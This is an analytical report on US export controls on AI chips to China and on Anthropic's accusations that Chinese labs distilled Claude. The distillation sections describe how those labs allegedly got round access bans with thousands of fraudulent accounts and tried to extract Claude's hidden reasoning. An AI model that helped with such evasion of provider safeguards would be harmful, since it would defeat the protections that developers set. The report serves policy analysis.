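Chinese companies also buy weaker Nvidia products legally, including more than a million gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. These cards mostly suit simpler work, such as reading a user's prompt. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Washington has also allowed limited shipments of the stronger H200 under licence.

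### Smuggling

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian maker of AI servers, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* names them as co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun.

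According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, and others repackaged them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The company's purchases in 2024 and 2025 totaled $2.5 billion. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. To get through a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them.

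Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, and a judge will sentence him on September 8, 2027 (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*). Liaw denies the charges, and Chang is a fugitive (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro is not a defendant. The company said in August that an independent review found its current senior managers did not know about the alleged scheme.

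US authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. It spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore is looking into possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps beyond. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

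Nobody has a reliable total for smuggling. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Washington banned the H20 in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025). The true figure is probably much higher. The Supermicro indictment alleges $510 million in diversions over a few weeks of the same period, so if both figures are right, one scheme accounted for about half of that $1 billion.

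At the time, a rack of eight B200 chips cost $420,000 to $490,000 in China. If the whole $1 billion had been spent on these racks, it would have bought 16,000 to 19,000 chips, with the total processing performance (TPP) of about 40,000 H100s. A year at that rate would bring in the equivalent of 160,000 H100s, less than a fifth of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's chips in 2026. The Institute for Progress figures that Astral Codex Ten used imply far more smuggling. In those figures, smuggling cuts America's advantage in new compute from 31 times to 10, which would require smuggled chips to provide roughly twice as much computing power as China's own production.

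Black-market prices suggest that smugglers can't meet demand. In 2025, B200 racks sold in China for about 50 percent more than in the United States. In the autumn of 2026, a rack of the newer B300 chips reportedly sold in China for $2.8 million, nearly five times the price of about $600,000 elsewhere. Better enforcement and growing demand for AI may each explain part of the increase. High prices also make smuggling more profitable.

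### Renting chips abroad

Chinese technology companies have been the biggest customers of data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle to lease 100,000 chips there, and Alibaba and ByteDance have sought similar long-term leases. Most of these data centres run chips such as the B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Even if all of Tencent's chips were the weaker B200, their total processing performance (TPP) would equal that of about 227,000 H100s, a quarter of the TPP Epoch expects from Huawei's 2026 output.

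Moonshot depends heavily on such arrangements. The White House said in July that Moonshot had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a facility in Thailand. Moonshot later discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe.

Chinese companies that rent chips instead of smuggling them get working, supported hardware and don't have to hide a shipment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting "a path of least resistance". But renters can lose access overnight, whereas a smuggled chip keeps working in China regardless of what the US government later decides.

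Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) that companies in Southeast Asia could legally buy the chips and rent them to Chinese firms. Export law allowed this because it regulated things that cross borders. A Malaysian company that sends an H100 to Beijing exports a chip, but if a customer in Beijing logs in to that chip in Malaysia, only data crosses the border.

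In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that selling remote access to computing capacity was outside its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider was not sending the user any goods, software or technology. The advice came years before companies trained large AI models on thousands of rented chips.

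BIS now says some of this renting has been illegal since October 2023, when it barred shipments of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. In its view, those words cover a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. BIS wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lawyers at Morrison Foerster call such claims about past deals "contestable". A BIS statement from October 2023 also counts against them. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) points out that BIS wrote then that it was worried about China renting compute and was still considering how to respond. BIS would have had little reason to write that if it thought the rule already covered renting.

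Nvidia had reportedly started setting its own limits, verbally telling its cloud partners that at least 51 percent of their services under new deals must go to non-Chinese firms. That share would keep the partners just within what the BIS test allows. Nvidia has not confirmed the instruction.

### The remote access rule

BIS released the new rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on November 19, with public comments open until January 19, 2027. BIS's press release (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too late on Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have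 held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

The rule still regulates chips, but whether a supplier needs a licence depends on who will use them. A company that supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States must first find out whether the data centre rents computing power to restricted customers. Restricted customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. If the supplier knows that these customers will together get more than 12 million TPP, it needs a licence. BIS decides applications case by case.

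An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. Figures from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) show that it takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
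| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 54,000 | 223 |

BIS adds together the computing power at data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one large system between several buildings. The rule also covers access through a middleman. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it covers using rented chips to train a model for a restricted company as well.

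A data centre that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold must also get a licence for the change of use. Operators that were already serving such companies when the rule took effect have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

Recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, are exempt only if the customer uses the computing power for nothing else and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. This exemption could help companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance keep their shopping and video services running abroad. But the same chips can train a language model, so BIS would have to find out how customers were using them.

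A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS considers the risk of smuggling through these countries unusually high. Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if their suppliers report each month what they shipped and to whom. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need licences too, except for some pre-approved companies.

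The exemption for American buyers doesn't apply to the worldwide test. Oracle, for example, could import chips into Malaysia without a country licence but would still need permission to rent 100,000 of them to Tencent.

### Will it work?

The first doubt, raised by WilmerHale, is whether existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access to chips, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new law. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS could reply that it still controls only the shipment and use of hardware, but that defence is weaker for chips that foreign data centre operators already own than for new shipments. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which existing prohibition would require those operators to get a licence.

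BIS may be able to get most operators to comply without winning that argument. Those that carry on without a licence may "face future export restrictions", and a data centre that can't buy the next generation of Nvidia chips will struggle to keep its other customers. The threat is weaker against a small operator that plans to run its current chips until they wear out.

Data centres may also struggle to identify their customers. Under the rule, they are expected to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, because a Chinese lab could rent through a new subsidiary or a spun-off company in Singapore. Sellers must be able to show BIS the results. If a data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

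This gives sellers a strong reason to ask questions, but no reliable way to tell when the answers are false. The people in the Supermicro case allegedly faked thousands of servers for an inspector who came in person, and misleading company records would be easier to produce.

Chinese firms can also stay under the limit by renting small clusters. BIS counts all the restricted customers at a data centre together, so ten Chinese firms that each rented 100 H100s at one site would exceed the limit. But it doesn't add up what a single firm rents at unconnected sites. Moonshot could in principle get 8,000 B200s by renting 320 from each of 25 unrelated operators.

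Such scattered chips would be much less useful for training a flagship model, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly. BIS would also count the sites as one if they were connected to share the work. Answering users' questions is easier to divide between sites, so small rentals could still help a lab serve customers. The limit is already tight for lawful businesses, at less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence.

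Data centres inside the United States are a larger gap. A chip in Virginia has never been exported, so the rule as written does not stop a Chinese company from renting it. American officials can investigate such a rental more easily, but they would need some other legal power to block it.

Much also depends on how BIS uses its discretion, because a case-by-case policy allows it to refuse nearly every application or approve most of them.

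### Early effects

Chinese AI companies rushed to reserve capacity abroad before the rule arrived. Since then, sellers have been looking for new buyers for thousands of B300s, many apparently meant for data centres with Chinese tenants, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that the hourly rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 in late October to $7.19 a month later. The drop of only 7 percent suggests that other customers can absorb most of the chips. Some operators are looking for customers in the United States.

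Reuters reported in late November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The story, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, also gives the most detailed account of what Chinese labs expect.

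Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. According to a person who knows its operations, the company expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The person thought Kimi K4 might not appear until about the middle of 2027 and said that capacity in China could not make up for the loss. Moonshot is looking for more chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using theirs. Chips in Europe would help only to a limited extent, because the worldwide test applies there too.

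This is one anonymous estimate of a worst case, and BIS may grant some licences. Moonshot is also more exposed than most of its rivals. Triolo told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while other developers combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If DeepSeek or Z.AI kept to their usual pace, a six-month delay at Moonshot would widen China's gap with the US by less than six months.

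Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but American labs' measures against distillation had already delayed the model, and a source said the new rule could push it into 2027. It will be hard to separate the effects of the rule from those of the distillation measures in the next few rounds of test scores. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects limits on distillation to slow updates to existing models first, and limits on compute to matter more for the large training runs behind new flagship models.

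China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and promised to take necessary measures, but didn't specify them. If Chinese labs can't rent American chips, some will use more domestic ones, which would bring Huawei more customers, and others may return to smuggling. The new licences for Southeast Asia are meant to make smuggling harder, but they don't change the profits from it.

### Chipmaking equipment

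The remote access rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to design advanced chips and have them manufactured abroad. But it barely addresses one part of Anthropic's request, because it adds no controls on the machines that SMIC and other plants use in China.

Washington can't easily close that gap alone, because many of the best machines come from allied countries. The October 2022 equipment controls mainly restricted American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* warned at the time that Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASM International could make substitutes within months. Unless Japan and the Netherlands imposed similar controls, the American firms would lose sales and China would still get its machines.

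In December 2024 the Biden administration offered countries such as Japan and the Netherlands exemptions from the US rules if they adopted similar ones of their own, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. This incentive was not enough, as Anthropic still saw gaps in 2026, chiefly in the sale and servicing of deep ultraviolet lithography machines. A ban on servicing could work faster than a ban on sales because it would affect machines already in Chinese plants. But it would be harder to get the Dutch to accept, because ASML, a Dutch company, earns money from servicing the machines.

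### The bills in Congress

Several bills would go further than the administration has.

| Bill | Main purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS clear authority over remote access to controlled chips | Passed the House in January, still awaiting a Senate vote in late November |
| Chip Security Act | Track AI chips to detect diversion | Senators still seeking to pass such a measure in mid-November |
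| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China | Senators still seeking to pass such a measure in mid-November |
| MATCH Act | Make allies match US limits on chipmaking equipment | Senators still seeking to pass such a measure in mid-November |
| Annual defence bill | Fund and direct the armed forces, with chip controls as a possible addition | Congress still weighing the chip provisions on December 3, according to the Washington Sun |

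The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of the doubt about BIS's legal authority. It could also cover chips inside the United States, which the November rule does not. Senators from both parties sponsor it, but an earlier version stalled in the Senate after passing the House in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes opposition from industry groups and from foreign governments wary of giving the US government such broad power over an international service. Nvidia warned its customers that the bill could expose cloud companies and their clients to legal action.

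The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling through location tracking, which could have revealed that Supermicro's servers were in China while inspectors looked at dummies in a warehouse. Tracking would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is. Officials have reportedly already hidden trackers in some shipments, and Nvidia requires Southeast Asian providers that want to become its cloud partners to use tracking software.

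The AI OVERWATCH Act targets the president's decisions more than China's evasion of export controls. It would let Congress review licences, such as those for the H200, before the chips are shipped. The MATCH Act comes closest to what Anthropic wants on chipmaking equipment, but it risks a dispute with the Netherlands and Japan.

Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. That makes the defence bill important, because Congress passes one every year and members often attach other measures to it.

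### How this compares with Anthropic's first request

The administration has done most about foreign data centres. In May, Anthropic pointed to the Remote Access Security Act as a way to deal with them, and six months later BIS issued a rule that does much of what the bill would do. The paper was at most one influence on the rule. The House had passed the bill four months before Anthropic published, and the rule appeared days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

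On smuggling, the new rule is stricter in one respect than Anthropic's detailed proposals of March 2025. Anthropic wanted to lower the number of H100s that buyers in many countries could order without review, which was then 1,700. For buyers in the five listed countries that have no American parent company, the limit on advanced chips is now zero. On legal sales, Washington has not gone as far as Anthropic wants, because it still considers licences for the H200, while Anthropic wants fewer such chips to reach China by any route.

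The request for bigger enforcement budgets has become more pressing because BIS now has to judge licence applications from data centres around the world, read monthly shipping reports and check whether foreign companies have correctly identified their customers' owners. The rule provides no extra money for that work, and only Congress can give BIS more.

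## What is a distillation attack, and how much do Chinese labs gain from it?

Anthropic uses the term "distillation attack" for training a model on the outputs of another company's model on a large scale and without permission. US officials use similar language, while Beijing calls distillation normal practice. Anthropic says distillation, like access to American chips, helps Chinese labs stay close to American ones.

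There is good evidence that Chinese labs have distilled American models on a large scale, but much less evidence of how much this has helped them. Anthropic's figures imply a gain of between three months and a year. An American researcher who trains models by distillation doubts that it was a crucial factor.

### How distillation works

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one of the likely ones. After "she poured the tea into a", a model might give "cup" 70 percent, "mug" 20 percent and "glass" 5 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original form of distillation in 2015. A "student" model learns to match all of its "teacher's" probabilities by reducing this error:

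error = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

The sum covers every possible next word, so the student model learns that "mug" was also a good choice. If it were trained on the finished sentence alone, it would learn only that "cup" came next.

A rival usually can't do this with Claude or GPT, because their developers don't reveal the information it requires. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the Olmo open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation now mostly means training on text that a model wrote, called synthetic data. A developer collects questions, has a stronger model answer them and trains its own model to predict the answers. The answers are more useful if they include the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, which American developers generally hide.

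Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method that labs often use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Lambert thinks distillation helped a version of Claude Sonnet outperform the larger Claude Opus for a time.

Companies also distill their competitors' models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly", according to Lambert's *The distillation panic* in Interconnects. The terms of service for Claude and GPT generally forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. Lambert says Anthropic and OpenAI have rarely enforced this, and he knows of only one prominent case in which corporate accounts were restricted before the recent Chinese ones.

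The Chinese cases differ in how the labs got access and how much they took. Because Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude, the labs allegedly used false accounts. Some also tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Lambert agrees that developers should be able to stop this, but would call it "jailbreaking or abuse" because he objects to the access rather than the training.

### The February accusation and what followed

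On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach through ordinary use. Anthropic bases its accusation on patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts targeting the same narrow skill.

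| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by AI agents, and the use and coordination of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, programming, data analysis, control of a computer, understanding of images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |

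MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for about 1 percent. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training a model. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

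Outsiders can't inspect the records behind these claims. But OpenAI also told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

Anthropic's later figures are much larger. In June it told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 (eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September it was attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July (Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). The two periods overlap, so the numbers can't be added.

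Anthropic also alleged in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' conversations to Claude, some containing sensitive information, and trained on the replies. In all, it has accused seven Chinese labs of distillation since February, including Xiaomi and Z.AI, CyberScoop reported.

Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra said in July that the company was closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week", Seth reported. That figure is hard to reconcile with the thousands of accounts in Anthropic's written accusations, unless the company closes most accounts before they are used much.

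### What a student model gains

Lambert estimates that the exchanges from MiniMax and Moonshot contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. A similar set of training examples for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks a set ten times that size would be reasonable. MiniMax and Moonshot therefore had enough to improve their models meaningfully. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made a negligible difference, and Lambert suspects that a small team collected them without much of the company knowing.

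If Alibaba's exchanges were equally long, they would contain 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens. But the number of tokens is a crude measure of what a lab gains, because researchers have often found that outputs from a particular teacher model make the student model worse, for reasons they can't easily predict.

The benefit also depends on the stage of training. Developers first train a new model on enormous amounts of text, then on good examples of the work they want, and finally by trial and error through reinforcement learning. Distilled answers mostly serve as examples in the second stage. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says this is also why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, since they have picked up Claude's phrases along with its skills.

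Such examples are most valuable when a lab enters a field where it has little experience. Lambert gives the example of research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. A few good solutions can get a Chinese model started, but it must then improve through its own attempts, which another company's model can't make for it. Generating those attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra likewise describes distilled data as a cold start and reinforcement learning as the source of the real leaps in ability.

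DeepSeek's use of Claude to grade answers could in principle also have helped with reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts it helped much, because there were few samples and such grading is unreliable.

Lambert reports that the teams behind OpenThoughts 3 and Olmo 3, two open-model projects from 2025 that published their training recipes, struggled to get better results by using the strongest available models as teachers. A smaller model was often the best teacher. If the same is true for Chinese labs, losing access to the newest Claude may matter less than it seems, because they could learn from older models or from one another's open-weight models.

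In an April memo, the White House also said that foreign actors can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models through distillation but can make similar models and sell them more cheaply, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic adds that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a lab that collects examples of good programming has no reason to collect examples of refusals, but the lab could still add its own safeguards.

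### How many months is it worth?

Chhabra gave the clearest estimate in July. The United States led by six to nine months, he said, but could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" if Chinese companies had not distilled its models. The gain to China depends on which ends of the two ranges belong together:

smallest gain: 12 − 9 = 3 months

largest gain: 18 − 6 = 12 months

Pairing the low figures with each other and the high figures with each other gives a gain of six to nine months, or half of the lead America would otherwise have had. The think tank IFP later estimated a gain of 6.5 months out of 13, which is also half. But Chhabra offered no calculation, and represents a company that wants the government to act.

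Lambert doubted in February that distillation was a crucial factor in the later stages of Chinese labs' training, or that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months. Lambert has since argued that distillation is becoming less important as labs do more reinforcement learning. The timing of some releases supports this. Anthropic's Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, so Fable 5 was probably released too late for Moonshot to distill it into K3. Moonshot credits K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture.

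The number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported for each lab in February doesn't match the labs' later success either. MiniMax had almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, yet the Chinese models that came closest to the frontier in 2026 were mostly from Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek. This suggests that distillation doesn't have a large effect, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic saw only the labs' use of Claude and may have missed some of it.

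Anthropic's paper cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's labs depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who said the labs use it to avoid investing in their own data. Both sources support the claim that distillation is common and saves money, but neither shows that Chinese labs couldn't manage without it.

In October 2026, Anthropic introduced safeguards that make it harder to extract Claude's reasoning, and OpenAI also tried to disrupt distillation that autumn. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that these measures were slowing Chinese development by late November. Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5 is one example. Z.AI had hoped to finish it by the end of the year before the new chip rule, so the delay before the rule was probably a month or two.

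The safeguards had slowed Moonshot too, and it had started distilling models from Google and Meta instead. That suggests Moonshot values distillation a good deal. It also means safeguards at two companies may only lead the labs to distill other companies' models.

These reports don't necessarily contradict Lambert. A lab that planned on cheap examples from Claude may need months to replace them, even if those examples contribute little to the finished model. The Zyphra researcher says China has plenty of experts who could write good examples, but that hiring them is slower and much more expensive than using Claude. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, expects the loss of distillation to be "a temporary setback for some labs" (Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*). He thinks it would hurt independent labs most, because companies such as ByteDance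 and Xiaomi have a lot of data from their own products.

Xu has also suggested that some distillation may be good for American labs, because Chinese labs that rely on it never learn how to take the lead. The research group Epoch AI agrees that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a lab catch up, but points out that catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later.

On present evidence, distillation has probably gained some Chinese labs a few months. A full year seems unlikely, because they still have to do so much of the training themselves. Ending distillation now might add less to the American lead than Chhabra's figures imply, because the labs would keep the models and skills they already have.

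### Could broad rules hurt American researchers?

Lambert worries that politicians will treat all distillation as theft. American academics and small companies use it constantly, often with outputs from Claude, GPT or Gemini, and the Olmo models were trained on outputs from a mixture of open and closed models. Large companies could afford lawyers to tell them which uses were safe, but a university group might stop using distillation.

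A rule could also affect Americans who have never distilled Claude. Many build on Chinese open-weight models, some of which may have gained part of their ability from American ones. Lambert doesn't expect a law that openly bans such models, but thinks unclear liability or burdensome paperwork could have much the same effect. Widely used replacements would take more than six months to develop, and by then many researchers would have moved to closed systems or other subjects. Nearly 200 American startups have urged the government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026).

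The investment firm Sequoia Capital notes in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that, under the present rules, a Western lab may not train a competing model on Claude's answers but may lawfully learn from a Chinese open-weight model that was allegedly trained on them.

Congress could avoid much of this harm by targeting fraudulent access instead of the training method. A law against using false identities to get around a ban would cover most of what Anthropic describes without affecting students who train small models on public data. Lambert expects that Chinese companies would continue distilling despite such a law, and he considers limits on chip sales far more effective.

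### What US law already covers

Anthropic asked in its paper for a "legislative clarification" that distillation attacks are illegal. American law already covers parts of the conduct, with gaps.

Contract law is the simplest route. Customers accept terms that forbid competing use, so Anthropic can close their accounts and sue for breach. But to sue successfully, it would have to prove who was behind the false accounts, and it would then have to collect damages from a company in China.

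Copyright law is less useful. US courts require a human author, so a rival that copies text Claude wrote on its own probably isn't infringing copyright.

Trade secret law allows civil suits and, under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, criminal charges. Prosecutors would struggle to argue that a model's answers are secret when any customer can buy them. They would have a better case over the reasoning that developers deliberately hide.

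The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that people who are entitled to information on a system don't break this law by getting it for a forbidden purpose. The ruling helps an ordinary customer who breaches the terms of service, but it helps less if the user was banned and came back under a false name. A new law could remove the doubt about whether the Act applies.

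The government can already impose sanctions under existing law. The Commerce Department can add a company to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to that company, and a 1977 law gives the president broad economic powers in an emergency.

### What Washington has done

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, sent federal agencies a memo that accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Kratsios promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, TechRadar reported.

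Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the government identify companies in China and Russia that improperly copy American models and consider sanctioning them. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that the draft also encouraged a centre where companies could share information about threats, something Anthropic later asked for. In a separate report, the House China committee recommended sending cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

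The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the most detailed official accusation in a joint advisory on September 8. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models each had allegedly targeted. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

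In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI. This is a much stronger claim than Lambert's. The figure of "billions of tokens" does little to support the agencies' claim, since a single set of examples for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, but Anthropic's figures suggest that the true total is far higher.

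| Measure | What it does | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo | Promises information and coordination for American companies | No comprehensive executive policy on distillation had followed by mid-October |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identifies offenders and prompts the government to consider sanctions | Unanimously approved in committee by mid-May, but supporters were still calling for its passage in mid-November |
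| Joint advisory | Names six companies and recommends defences | Published on September 8, with no penalties attached |
| Sanctions | Would restrict business with the accused companies | Reportedly under consideration in July, with no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October |

The October positions come from Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), and the November one from Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three China bills to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The bills are the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, and all three concern chips or chipmaking equipment. Huizenga's bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

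Anthropic has so far received official support and some help with sharing information, but not the penalties or legal clarification it wanted. Only the companies' own measures are reported to have slowed Chinese labs.

### Beijing's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory on September 9 in a statement that National Law Review translated in full. The ministry called the accusations baseless and without legal foundation. It described distillation as a neutral technique that model companies worldwide, including those in the United States, use to learn from one another. It said the technique helps models learn more efficiently and helps developing countries share in the benefits of AI.

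The ministry accused Washington of double standards. It said that China shares its open models with American companies, and that those companies' own reports show they extensively distill Chinese models. It also accused US security agencies of serving private interests and endorsing unfair terms in American companies' user agreements, such as broad geographical restrictions. The ministry said the threats of sanctions were meant to suppress competition and protect an American monopoly on computing power and data.

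The statement ended by saying that China was willing to discuss AI with the United States on equal terms, as the two countries' leaders had agreed. It also said China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but didn't specify what these would be.

The ministry is right that American companies distill Chinese models. Lambert says Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight ones. But the developers of those models published them for others to use and modify, whereas Anthropic forbids Chinese companies to use Claude at all. Even if that ban is unfair, its unfairness would not show that the accounts were genuine.

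The foreign ministry did not address the details either. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that Mao answered none of the allegations against particular companies and that no public rebuttal from the companies was known.

The Commerce Ministry had argued more specifically in July that Chinese models had come out at around the same time as leading American ones. That is a fair objection to the claim that Chinese labs copy each new American model before releasing their own, but it doesn't rule out training on earlier American models, or switching to a new one partway through, as MiniMax allegedly did.

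### The pirated books

Jeffrey Ding argued in ChinAI that Anthropic is a poor messenger because it recently agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it pirated half a million books.

The distillation dispute resembles the copyright dispute over Claude's training data, since in both a company is accused of taking material improperly to avoid the expense of getting it another way. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic makes a similar distinction about distillation, accepting the training method as legitimate but objecting to fraudulent access.

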